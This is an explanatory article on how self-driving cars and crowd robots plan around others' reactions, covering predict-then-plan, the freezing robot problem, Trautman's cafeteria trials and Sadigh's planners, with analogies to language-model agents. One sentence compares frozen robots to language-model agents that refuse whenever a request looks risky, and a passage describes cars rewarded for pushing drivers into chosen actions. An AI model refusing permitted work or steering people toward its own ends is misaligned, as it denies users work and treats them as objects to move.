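# What self-driving research teaches about AI agents that must model other agents' reactions to them

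## Why does it matter that others react to what an AI agent does?

An AI agent that acts among people or other AI agents changes what they do. A self-driving car that moves toward a gap in traffic may make the driver behind it brake, or speed up to close the gap. A shopping program that names a low price may get a better counter-offer or lose the seller. Neither the car nor the program can treat the behaviour of others as fixed, because its own next move partly causes it. Roboticists have worked on this problem since about 2010, mainly with self-driving cars and robots that move through crowds, and some of their results may help people who build agents from language models.

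In a 2009 test, a car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, could not get through a four-way stop, a junction without traffic lights where every driver must stop and then take turns. Richtel and Dougherty (2015) reported in the New York Times article *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem* that the car kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go. They kept edging forward, looking for an advantage, so the car stayed where it was.

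The car correctly saw that the other cars were moving, but it didn't allow for the effect of its own standing still, which presumably encouraged them to keep coming. Google responded by changing how its cars behaved. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team that wrote fixes for problems found in road tests, told Johnson (2014), in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*, that the cars now inched forward decisively when their turn came, so that other drivers would not try to beat them through the junction. On freeways they kept a shorter gap to the car ahead than some driving manuals recommend, to discourage people from darting into it. Dmitri Dolgov, the project's principal engineer, called driving "a social game" in Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015).

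Caution may also have made Google's cars more likely to be hit. In 12 of the 16 minor accidents that Fortune (2015) counted, a human driver ran into the back of a Google car. Google rejected the idea that its cars' caution caused crashes.

Four-way stops are hard because drivers have to interact. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), counts two road users as interacting when the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time seems to influence what they do. Two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights do not usually interact in this sense, because the light determines who goes. Without a light, the law only partly determines what drivers should do. For example, it forbids a driver changing lanes in dense traffic from hitting anyone, but does not specify how to get the others to make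 room.

### Predict-then-plan

Self-driving software commonly works in stages: perception, prediction, planning, and control. The prediction stage forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds, and the planning stage then searches for a path around those predicted positions. This approach, called predict-then-plan, implicitly assumes that the car's actions don't affect what others do.

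Let *a* be the car's action, *h* a human driver's action, and *R(a, h)* how good the combination is for the car. Predict-then-plan makes one forecast *ĥ* from what the car has observed so far, then picks the *a* that maximises *R(a, ĥ)*. But if the driver reacts to the car, *h* depends on *a*, and the car should maximise *R(a, h(a))* instead. The two calculations are guaranteed to choose the same action only if *h* stays the same whatever the car does, which is what predict-then-plan assumes.

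According to Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) in *INTERACT*, more accurate forecasts cannot fix the problem because the link between forecast and plan is missing. The usual result is timid driving. In the extreme case, known as the freezing robot problem, a robot stops or hesitates because its planner rates every way forward as unsafe. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes the timidity to a built-in assumption that the car will be the one to yield.

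*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that most existing systems still predict how others will move and then fit the car's path to that prediction. Distelzweig and colleagues note that on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates driving from real traffic logs, the strongest earlier planners to reason about surrounding traffic assumed that every other vehicle would hold its speed. Systems with more elaborate models of reactions had not driven better. Most driving is lane keeping, where reactions hardly matter, so a planner that wrongly ignores them can still score well on average. Distelzweig and colleagues' new system, which forecasts reactions, gained most in interactive scenes.

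### The four-way stop as a game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A reward is a number that scores an outcome for one player. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as "wait until everyone else has stopped" or "creep forward unless somebody else does". The table gives illustrative rewards for one car and one driver who reach a junction at the same time. The first number in each cell is the car's reward, and the second is the driver's.

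| | Driver waits | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Car goes** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

Going first is worth 3 and going second is worth 1. If both wait they waste time, and if both go they collide.

A best response is the action that serves a player best, given what the other does. If the driver goes, the car's best response is to wait (1 beats −10); if the driver waits, it is to go (3 beats 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which each player's action is a best response to the other's, so that neither gains by changing alone. Two cells qualify: the car goes while the driver waits, and the driver goes while the car waits. (In a third equilibrium both gamble, each going with probability 3/14, and each can expect only about 0.2.)

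The table does not determine which of the two cells the players will end up in. If a predict-then-plan car forecasts "the driver will go", it waits, and that decides the outcome. The driver then goes and the forecast comes true, so the car's records will never show it as a mistake. With a single driver the loss is small, 1 instead of 3. But at a busy junction another driver pulls up, the car makes the same calculation and waits again, and it gets stuck much as Google's car did in 2009.

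In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other chooses its best response. If the car leads, the driver's best response is to wait if the car goes and to go if the car waits. Going scores 3 for the car and waiting scores 1, so the car goes. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* labels predict-then-plan "human leader", which fits because a car that plans this way treats everyone else as the leader.

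Leading works only if the follower sees the move and reacts as expected. If the driver gives way to a moving car with probability *q* and otherwise drives on, going is worth 3*q* − 10(1 − *q*), which exceeds the safe payoff of 1 only if *q* is above 11/13, or about 85%. If the collision is scored at a more realistic −100, the threshold rises to 98%. This is an argument for caution, and it helps explain inching, in which the car commits a little at a time and can still stop if others show no sign of letting it go. A Google spokeswoman told the New York Times in 2015 that the car looked for such signs while asserting its turn.

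So far the driver's rewards have been known numbers. On a real road the car has to estimate them, and the standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. It infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, writes a driver's reward as a weighted sum, *w · φ*, where *φ* is a list of features, such as the distance to the lane boundary or to other cars, and *w* is the weight the driver puts on each. People drive in a simulator, and the algorithm searches for weights that make the driving they chose earn more reward than the alternatives. Somebody who always brakes early gets a heavy weight on distance. The car can then use the weights to predict how such a driver would probably react to a move the car has never tried.

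How others react to an AI agent depends on their priorities. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that on 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back freeway traffic to clear debris when a driverless Waymo edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitated. A commuter might have let it in, but the officers closed the gap because they were trying to keep all traffic behind them. The software may not have recognised the police line at all, which is a different fault from misjudging a reaction. Either way, a move that works at a four-way stop failed with people who had a different aim.

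Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways that month after several incidents, including this one, and that the company then issued a recall, in the form of a software update, over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 American cities in August and that its cars were still meeting situations they were not prepared for.

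### An opening offer is a move too

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue text. A language-model agent is a system built on such a model that takes actions, such as sending offers or making purchases, as well as producing text. Typically, a program gives the model a goal and a description of the situation. The program then carries out the action the model writes, reports the result to the model, and repeats the process.

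Suppose such an agent is buying a used bicycle for someone who would pay up to $480. The seller asks $500 but would privately take $400. From many past sales, the agent forecasts that the seller will counter at $470 and that the two sides will then split the difference. If the agent treats that forecast as fixed, a lower opening offer always looks better, and it expects an offer of $200 to lead to a price of $335. But the seller finds $200 insulting and stops replying.

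An agent that expected the seller to react would calculate differently. Suppose an opening offer of $450 looks eager, draws a counter-offer of $480 and leads to a deal at $465, while an opening of $380 draws $450 and leads to a deal at $415. The buyer then gains $15 by opening at $450, $65 by opening at $380 and nothing by making the insulting offer, so the agent should open at $380. This is the same calculation the leader makes at the four-way stop, with dollars as rewards, but here the roles alternate because the agent must also respond to the seller's counter-offer. Each counter-offer is also evidence about the lowest price the seller would take, and inferring that price from the seller's behaviour is a simple case of inverse reinforcement learning.

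A self-driving car that assumes nobody will react to it drives timidly. In this example, the same assumption makes the agent rash, because it forecasts the same behavior from the seller whatever it offers and ignores that the seller could walk away. The error can therefore look different in different settings.

Driving and bargaining also differ in how agents communicate. Wang and colleagues observe that drivers often prefer implicit signals, such as slowing down or speeding up, to explicit ones. A bargaining agent uses words and can give reasons, make promises or bluff. It has far too many possible moves to list in a table, and nobody can write equations for how a conversation unfolds as engineers can for how a car moves.

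### From Waymo to Gemini

Researchers in the field themselves compare robots with language models, and Anca Dragan has done so most publicly. She wrote her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University on robot motion that people can read, then ran a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. A biographical page, *Anca Dragan*, lists her as an adviser to Waymo's Behavior team, which was responsible for prediction and planning. She says in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) that she spent one day a week at Waymo for six years. In December 2023, in a talk published as *Optimized Misalignment* (Dragan, 2023), she announced that she was joining Google DeepMind as director for AI safety and alignment, a job that includes work on Gemini, Google's family of language models.

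Anca Dragan described the two halves of her research on the Lex Fridman Podcast while she was still consulting for Waymo: coordinating with people who act in the same space, and finding out what people want a robot to do. Her example of the first was similar to Google's four-way stop. Self-driving cars fail to merge because they predict that traffic will keep coming and stay out of its way, although drivers might slow down if the car inched forward. She also said that the underlying principles were fairly independent of the application, and that systems other than physical robots need to predict human behaviour.

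When Dragan turned to language models, she mostly drew on the second half. In an undated abstract, *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, she promises lessons from robotics on learning good reward models and asks how they "might transfer" to large pretrained models. Judging by Brown's report, *AI agents that do what we want*, her October 2023 Berkeley lecture had the same theme. In her December 2023 talk, she said that for "an LLM, a robot, whatever", the reward is in a person's head and the agent must infer it from what the person says and does.

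Dragan recalled that in 2015 and 2016 Sadigh, then in her group, was learning reward functions by asking people which of two behaviours was better. This approach later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots.

Dragan also drew warnings from robotics. Inferring a person's reward requires a model of how people choose. The usual model treats them as noisily rational, meaning that the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward. Dragan called this model useful but also "completely wrong", and reported theoretical work in which a tiny error in the human model, in just the wrong place, ruins the inferred reward.

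By 2024 Dragan saw one large difference between the two fields. She used to worry that a robot sent to clean a room would sweep away a house of cards because it lacked the knowledge that someone valued it. She said Gemini has that knowledge, and her worry had become that nobody can reliably turn it into the objective the model optimises. In the abstract of *What to optimize for*, her July 2025 lecture at a machine-learning conference, she likewise treats the choice of goal as a deeper question than the method of pursuing it.

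So her authority supports one part of the comparison, that both kinds of agent must infer what people want from imperfect evidence. It gives less support to the claim that language-model agents should anticipate reactions as a merging car does. Testing that claim requires experiments on language models, which researchers have begun to run in three situations. The first is negotiation, where each offer shapes the reply. The second is deciding when to defer, whether by asking, waiting or refusing, while the people the agent works for adjust to its habits. The third arises when an agent tends to give way and the people or other AIs it deals with have noticed this.

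## Why do cautious robots freeze in crowds?

Researchers first analysed the freezing robot problem for robots moving among pedestrians, where gaps are small and there are no traffic rules for who goes first. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) reported that the problem begins once a crowd passes a certain level of complexity, and that the robot may make unnecessary manoeuvres instead of stopping. A workable path usually exists, since the people around the robot get through.

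Trautman and Krause argued that the robots froze because their planners did not account for the way pedestrians routinely make room for each other. Most researchers at the time blamed poor forecasts.

### Why better forecasts are not enough

A common way to forecast a pedestrian's path is to assume that they will keep their current speed and direction, with some random variation. The variation adds up with each second of the forecast, and no new observations arrive to reduce it, so the area where the person might be keeps growing. Trautman (2013) calls this an uncertainty explosion in the doctoral thesis *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, which sets out the argument in full. In a crowd, a robot that has to avoid every place a person might be soon has no path left, so it stops.

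Suppose two walkers, each 0.5 m wide, approach a robot side by side. Their centres are 2.0 m apart, which leaves a gap of 1.5 m, so a robot 0.6 m wide fits with 0.45 m to spare on each side. If the robot knows each walker's sideways speed only to within 0.3 m per second, the uncertainty in their positions uses up those margins 1.5 seconds into the forecast. The planner then finds no path between the walkers, even though they are leaving the robot plenty of room.

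Better forecasts do solve the problem in this case. Some researchers built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Others capped the uncertainty at a low value, reasoning that the robot would soon make new observations and plan again.

If the walkers are 1.0 m apart, centre to centre, the gap between them is 0.5 m and the robot doesn't fit. A perfect forecast would only confirm that there is no path. But if each walker shifts 0.15 m outward, the gap becomes 0.8 m and the robot passes with 0.1 m on either side. The forecast may have been right about where the walkers would go if the robot stayed away, but it missed this path because the path exists only if the robot approaches and they respond.

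Trautman generalizes this argument by assuming a planner that knows every pedestrian's true future path and scores each robot path by its length plus penalties for collisions, where lower is better. Because the pedestrians' paths are fixed, each extra person uses up more of the same floor, and the robot's best available score rises without limit as the crowd grows. Uncertain forecasts spread each person over still more of the floor, so they can only raise that score. Even with perfect forecasts, which are the best case for predict-then-plan, the robot therefore freezes in a dense enough crowd. It can also freeze in a fairly empty hall if a few people walking shoulder to shoulder block its way.

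This argument doesn't establish that people will make room for a robot, because Trautman's early evidence was about how people move around each other. In overhead video of a doorway at ETH Zurich, a group walking abreast spread out when somebody came toward them.

### Forecasting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman treated the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecast all the paths jointly, with a model called interacting Gaussian processes. He rejected the assumption that everyone will give way to whatever path the robot picks, because it implies that the robot fully controls the crowd, and a planner that relied on it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

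The model first forecasts each person's path separately, using a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Here the curves are the paths the person might take. Given the person's positions so far, the process yields a most likely path and a spread around it. Trautman fitted the distribution to recorded pedestrian tracks, so the paths are mostly straight with some gentle curves. The model treats a probable destination as a noisy observation of where the path ends. It also includes a distribution over the robot's own paths, tied to the robot's goal.

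The model then combines these forecasts:

p(robot, crowd | data) = (1/Z) · ψ · ∏ p(each path | data)

The product ∏ on its own would treat everyone as independent. The term ψ lowers the probability of any joint future in which two of them come close, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For every pair and every time step, ψ contains the factor

1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With *α* at 0.99 the factor is 0.01 for two people on the same spot, 0.40 at distance *h* and 0.99 at three times *h*.

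Suppose *h* is 0.3 m and the robot goes between the walkers who are 1.0 m apart. Its centre passes 0.5 m from each of theirs if neither moves, and 0.65 m if each shifts by 0.15 m. Over a passage of five time steps, ψ is about six times as large when they shift. But shifting is less probable under each walker's own forecast, which points straight ahead. If that forecast has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the two shifts together multiply the probability by about 0.78. Together, these two factors make the future in which the walkers make room about five times as probable as the one in which they hold their line. Whether the robot goes between them depends on how that future compares with those in which it waits or goes around them.

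To search for the most probable joint future, the program samples one path for each person and one for the robot, weights the combination by ψ, and repeats this many times. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most probable joint future, observes what everyone did, and starts again, about ten times a second. Its plan is therefore the model's forecast of what someone in its position would do.

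Trautman later criticized his own method. In *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017), he calculated that covering the options of *n* people over *T* time steps takes on the order of 2^(2nT) samples. For five people and ten steps that is 2^100, so any real system tries only a tiny fraction of the options and may miss the best one. He also objected that ψ treats every pair alike, although some people are more willing to adjust than others.

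### The cafeteria trial

Trautman first tried the model on the Zurich video, giving it the same start and goal as a real pedestrian in each of ten episodes. Its paths averaged 370 pixels in length, against 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that did not model cooperation and mostly went around the crowd. But the people in the video had already made room for a human pedestrian, and they could not react to the model's paths.

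*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports the live test, which took place in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The robot had to travel 6 m through the lunchtime crowd between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the patrons, and the planners received the tracks of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Over about three months, the team made around 800 attempts and collected 488 completed runs, including those that ended in an emergency stop.

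An operator walked close to the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision. Those runs counted as unsafe.

| Planner | How it treats people | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | Forecasts their paths, allowing for several possible destinations, and expects no reaction to the robot | 126 | 63% |
| Interacting, one destination each | Expects people and robot to make room for each other | 89 | 28% |
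| Interacting, several possible destinations | Same, with the better individual forecasts | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive | Looks half a second ahead, drives straight, and slows or stops for anyone in the way | 80 | None, by design |
| Human with a remote control | Uses own judgement | 85 | None |

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the better of the two interacting planners. It also did more than twice as badly as the simpler one, even though it had better forecasts of where each person was heading. The second comparison fairly directly supports the 2010 argument that modelling cooperation matters more than refining individual forecasts.

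The non-cooperative robot seldom literally froze. Its planner found no path through the crowd, so the robot crept along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to be safe. Some of the 63% is therefore due to this robot's steering and this room's walls. In an open space, the same planner might have made long detours instead.

The reactive planner never endangered anybody, but it froze in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. It stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin.

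Trautman and colleagues also report that, at densities near one person per square metre, the robot took about as long to cross with the interacting planner with several destinations as it did under human operators, but the human operators never needed an emergency stop. Modelling interaction raised the density at which the robot got into trouble, but above 0.8 people per square metre, when patrons stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all the planners that steered through the crowd failed consistently. In the two densest groups of runs, the interacting planner with several destinations was unsafe five times out of five, and the one with a single destination 11 times out of 14.

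The operator may also have biased the results. The team acknowledged that a person walking within a few metres of the robot probably influenced the crowd, and tried to keep that presence the same in every run. Even so, if patrons made extra room because a man was following the robot, this would have most helped the planners that counted on people making room. According to the thesis, Trautman was always the operator, so the designer of the interacting planners also judged when a run had become unsafe. These biases alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 63% against 19%, but they make its exact size less reliable.

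### What if people don't make room?

The main objection to relying on cooperation is that the robot will sometimes drive at people who don't cooperate. Some may not have seen it. The Caltech robot was originally a low base carrying a camera and a laptop, and patrons hardly noticed it once density passed 0.3 people per square metre, so the team enlarged it to roughly the volume of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. Other people may see a robot and block it on purpose. One patron kept stepping in front of the Caltech robot as it turned to look for a way out, and this behaviour becomes a more serious problem with cars that always yield.

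Trautman answers that cooperation is only an expectation in the model, which observations can overturn. As the robot nears somebody who isn't moving aside, the evidence that they won't move outweighs the prior belief that they will, and the robot goes around them. This is a good answer for a robot with a top speed of 0.3 m per second that can stop in half a second, because it travels at most 15 cm in that time. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 m every second and would need the same evidence much sooner.

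Leaving cooperation out isn't automatically safe either, as the non-cooperative planner's record shows. The reactive planner supports the objection better, since it avoided all harm by standing still. The strength of that defence depends on the setting, because standing still causes few problems in a cafeteria but more on a busy road. Language-model agents that refuse whenever a request looks risky face a similar trade-off.

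A robot trained in simulation could learn to barge through crowds if the simulated people always step aside. The benchmark in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) prevents this by simulating people who avoid one another but ignore the robot. As a result, the robot can't learn that real people make room. This limitation matters fairly little in the benchmark, because 20 people in a 12 by 12 m space (only 0.14 per square metre) usually leave a free path.

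### Avoiding the crowd, or learning to cross it

Some engineers have tried to reduce freezing without explicitly modelling cooperation. One approach trains a policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarding it for reaching the goal and penalising collisions and sharp turns. *DenseCAvoid* (Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues, 2020) supplements such a policy with forecasts of where pedestrians will move. When three or four simulated pedestrians suddenly appeared 1 to 1.5 m ahead, the robot froze in 5% of trials, compared with 33% using the same sensors without forecasts and 53% using a camera alone. When the pedestrians appeared less than a metre away, every version froze every time, which the team attributed to a limit on how fast the robot could turn.

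Forecasts help when free space exists and the robot needs to find it in time. This is compatible with Trautman and Krause's 2010 argument, which is about crowds with no free space left.

Another approach is to keep the robot out of places where it would probably get stuck. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that identifies the pedestrians who are closing in on the robot, predicts their positions a short time ahead and draws the smallest convex shape around those positions. It then turns the robot just far enough to avoid that zone, passing behind people where it can. In a simulated corridor with 15 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 60% of attempts with Frozone, compared with 10% for the learned policy it was steering on its own and 20% for DenseCAvoid. When a single pedestrian walked straight at the robot from 3 m away and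 stopped in front of it, the robot never froze with Frozone but always froze with the three comparison methods.

Frozone answers the safety objection by assuming that people won't cooperate, but it is limited to moderate crowds. Above one person per square metre, it switches back to the learned policy. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues concede that without human cooperation they can reduce freezing but not eliminate it.

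A robot with several places to visit can avoid trouble even earlier by planning its route around crowds. *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that predicts where people will gather and chooses the robot's route accordingly. The researchers tested it on data from a shopping mall and in a simulated museum. This approach works for a delivery round with some slack in it, but not for a robot whose only way out is through the crowd.

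Learned policies have since been tested in much denser simulated crowds. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a robot among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3 by 3 m square and tested it with up to 21, or 2.3 people per square metre. Several well-known earlier systems had faced only about 0.1 per square metre. Large penalties for collisions can teach a robot to stand still, so the researchers added a smaller penalty for coming close to people and reduced it as the crowd grew denser. With 21 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal without touching anyone in 86% of runs, compared with 12% and 10% for two older learned methods. It was stationary less than 1% of the time.

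A standard method called ORCA managed 75% in the same crowd and froze more as density rose, even though it was given everyone's exact position and velocity. ORCA assumes cooperation, with each party taking half the responsibility for avoiding the other. In a tight crowd, that fixed split can still leave no permissible velocity, so a planner's assumption about cooperation has to fit what the people nearby will do. Zhang and colleagues' pedestrians followed a programmed rule that real pedestrians may not follow.

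Evidence from real crowds is scarcer. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that looks for a group already walking in roughly the same direction and follows it, as people do in a packed station. Because the robot uses space that others have opened, it depends less on people making way for it. In simulation, it froze less than the comparison methods, both when pedestrians reacted to it and when they followed recorded paths. It then moved through dense crowds in a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka without retraining.

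*TASC* (November 2026), a paper on service robots, still explained freezing much as Trautman and Krause had: robots freeze because their planners don't model how people make room. Its survey of methods includes a demonstration in which a physical robot moved among virtual pedestrians. Such a test can check the robot's steering but not whether real people would step aside.

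## How can a car plan around the reactions it will cause?

Trautman's robot forecast everyone's movements jointly, including its own, and then followed its part of the forecast. The planner in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) instead predicts how a nearby driver would respond to each plan the car might follow, then picks the plan that turns out best for the car given that response.

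For any plan *u_R* that the car considers, a model of the driver finds the driver's best response:

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The car then maximises its own reward through that response:

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

Here *x* is the current position, heading and speed of both cars, and each *u* is a sequence of steering and acceleration commands. *R_H* is the driver's reward, *R_R* is the car's, and "argmax" means the choice that makes the reward largest. The second line applies *R(a, h(a))* from the four-way stop to whole manoeuvres instead of single moves.

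The driver's reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Its weights came from one person's driving in a simulator among cars that followed preset routes, according to Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), which describes the work in full.

A made-up merge shows how this calculation changes the car's plan. Suppose the car moves a distance *c* toward the next lane and the driver there slows down by *b*. The driver's reward is −b² − 2(b − c)², because the driver dislikes losing speed and also dislikes braking by much more or less than the car's move calls for. The car's reward is 2c − c² − (c − b)², which rewards progress and penalizes the effort of steering and the danger of moving further than the driver has made room for. The driver's best response is b = 2c/3. A car that assumes the driver won't react sets *b* to 0 and moves over by 0.5. A car that substitutes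 2c/3 for *b* moves over by 0.9, because it counts on the driver slowing down.

Real manoeuvres have no such simple formula, so the planner starts with a rough plan and keeps adjusting it in whatever direction raises the car's reward. For this it needs to know how the driver's response would shift if the plan changed slightly. At the driver's best response the slope of *R_H* is zero, and it must still be zero after the plan changes. From this Sadigh derives

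∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

In the made-up merge, the two second derivatives are −6 and 4, so the formula gives 2/3, as before. With this formula, the planner ran in close to real time. It finds a plan that small changes can't improve, though a very different plan might be better.

Throughout the manoeuvre, the car plans a few steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes where both cars are, and plans again. If the driver doesn't brake as predicted, the next plan starts from the driver's real position. But the weights in the driver's reward stay the same, so the model may keep predicting that the driver is about to brake.

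### Ten drivers in a simulator

A poster by Sadigh and colleagues illustrates that a car merges behind a human driver if it treats the driver as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead if it models the driver's response and anticipates braking. The team also rewarded the car for particular effects on the driver. When rewarded for slowing the driver, the car cut in front. When rewarded for moving the driver further to the left or right, it blocked two lanes so that the driver moved to the third. To get a driver to cross an intersection first, it backed up slightly. The researchers chose these effects, and the optimisation found the actions that produced them, including reversing, which nobody had programmed as a signal.

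Ten people with at least two years' driving experience then drove against the planner, using a steering wheel and pedals and watching the road from above on a screen. In the control runs, the car's reward covered only speed, safety and staying on the road, while the other runs added the term for the intended effect.

All three effects appeared. Drivers went more slowly (F(1,160) = 228.54), moved further to the intended side (F(2,227) = 55.58), and crossed the intersection first more often (χ²(1,129) = 106.41). An *F* value compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them, and would be near 1 if the added term made no difference. Each result had less than a 1 in 10,000 probability of being so large by chance. The drivers reacted in the intended direction but didn't match the model's predictions exactly.

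This is good evidence that a car can change what drivers do, at least in a simulator, but weaker evidence that the driver model is accurate. Almost anyone brakes when a car cuts in front of them, so a much cruder model would probably have passed the first test too.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested the model itself. They rebuilt it from Sadigh's equations and published code, fitted it to recorded highway driving, and checked whether it chose the same manoeuvres as the drivers, such as changing lanes or following the car ahead. Its choice matched in only 40% of its predictions, and it didn't carry out the manoeuvres as human drivers do either. They didn't calculate how much harm these errors would do in a particular planner. They also point out that people may drive differently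 in a top-down simulator because it has no sensation of motion and no risk of injury.

### The cost of a slightly optimistic model

Merging usually saves a few seconds but can cause a fatal crash. Suppose merging is worth 10 if the other driver yields and −1,000 if not, and staying in the lane is worth 0. If the driver yields with probability *p*, merging is worth 10*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), which is better than staying only when *p* is above 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%.

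Suppose the model estimates *p* at 99.5% when the true figure is 95%. The planner calculates 9.95 − 5, an expected gain of about 5, and merges. The true value is 9.5 − 50, an expected loss of about 40. An error of 4.5 percentage points, small in most forecasting, reverses the decision here. The 2016 planner is even more vulnerable to such errors because it plans around the driver's single best response, as if *p* were 100%.

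Optimisation adds to the danger, because a planner that searches many plans for the highest predicted reward will tend to pick those where the model overestimates people's willingness to yield.

Experience corrects such an error slowly. If 95% of drivers actually yield, there is a 36% chance that the first 20 all do. To rule out a yield rate below 99% with 95% confidence, the car needs about 300 merges in similar conditions in which every driver yields.

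The car can instead test the driver's reaction before committing to the merge. Suppose it first nudges toward the lane, at a penalty of 1, then merges if the driver makes room and pulls back safely if not. With 95% of drivers yielding, the expected value is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. If the car mistakes a fraction *r* of the refusals for yielding, the expected value falls by another 50*r*, so it stays positive as long as *r* is below 17%. Nudging first can therefore be worthwhile in traffic where merging immediately is not, provided the car can read the driver's reaction and still has time to pull back.

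### Nudging to see who is paying attention

In a companion paper, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the car makes such moves deliberately. The driver has a hidden state φ, either attentive or distracted, and the car keeps a belief *b*(φ), the probability it gives to each. After every step it updates the belief by how well each state explains what the driver just did:

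new b(φ) ∝ b(φ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, φ)

The car's reward is then

H(old b) − H(new b) + λ · r_goal

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two states, and in units of bits, it is 1 when both are equally probable and 0 when the car is certain. The first part pays the car for becoming less uncertain. The second covers its ordinary goals, including not crashing, and λ sets how much they count.

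Suppose the car initially assigns equal probability to the other driver being attentive or distracted. If the car stays in its lane, an attentive driver keeps a steady speed 90% of the time and a distracted one 95%, so observing the driver reduces the entropy of the car's estimate by less than 0.01 bits on average. If the car nudges over, an attentive driver slows down 80% of the time and a distracted one 10%. The probability that the driver is attentive then rises to 0.89 if the driver slows and falls to 0.18 otherwise. The nudge reduces the entropy by 0.4 bits on average, so the planner will choose it unless the risk outweighs the information.

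The optimisation led the car to nudge into the driver's lane, brake lightly in front of a driver behind it, and inch into an intersection, much as Google's cars had learned to do after 2009.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried these scenarios in the simulator, sometimes paying attention to the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The probing car identified both states more accurately than a car that only watched. Averaged over both cars and over time, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 66% when the driver was attentive and 34% when the driver was distracted. These averages include early moments when the car had little evidence, but they are far from the 99% that the merge above required.

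When the car found that a driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less, and at the intersection stopped or even reversed to make space. This matters because distracted drivers, whom the nudge is meant to detect, are also the least likely to avoid it. The team had no model learned from distracted people, so they took the general driver model and lowered the weight on avoiding collisions, which may not be how somebody on a phone drives.

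Sadigh and colleagues acknowledged that probing could change how the driver behaves, for example by making a defensive driver aggressive, and that they hadn't asked whether people would accept it. A later version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reported that probing improved efficiency as well as the estimates. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) proposes also asking the people who encounter the automated car. In its simulated merges, human drivers rated how safe they felt and how aggressive or predictable the other car seemed, with encounters between two human drivers as the baseline.

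### What if the driver doesn't follow?

The 2016 planner makes the car the leader and the driver a pure follower. Sadigh assumes that the driver knows the car's plan for the next few steps, takes it as given, and never tries to change it. She argues that the planning horizon is short enough for drivers to extrapolate from what the car is doing, that people don't work out game equilibria in everyday tasks, and that computing them would take too long. She concedes that the model would fail with adversaries.

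In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, including Sadigh and Dragan, objected that this only swaps the roles in predict-then-plan, so the driver now treats the car's path as fixed.

Their alternative method plans at two levels. The upper level looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified model of both cars. At each step the car acts, the other driver responds to that action, and both choose again from the resulting state. The program solves this game backward from the last step, which gives a value to every combination of positions and speeds. The lower level plans exact steering and acceleration for the next half second, taking into account the upper level's value for the state the car will reach. The car still leads, but only one step at a time, so the other driver doesn't need to know its whole plan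 and the car can plan on adapting later.

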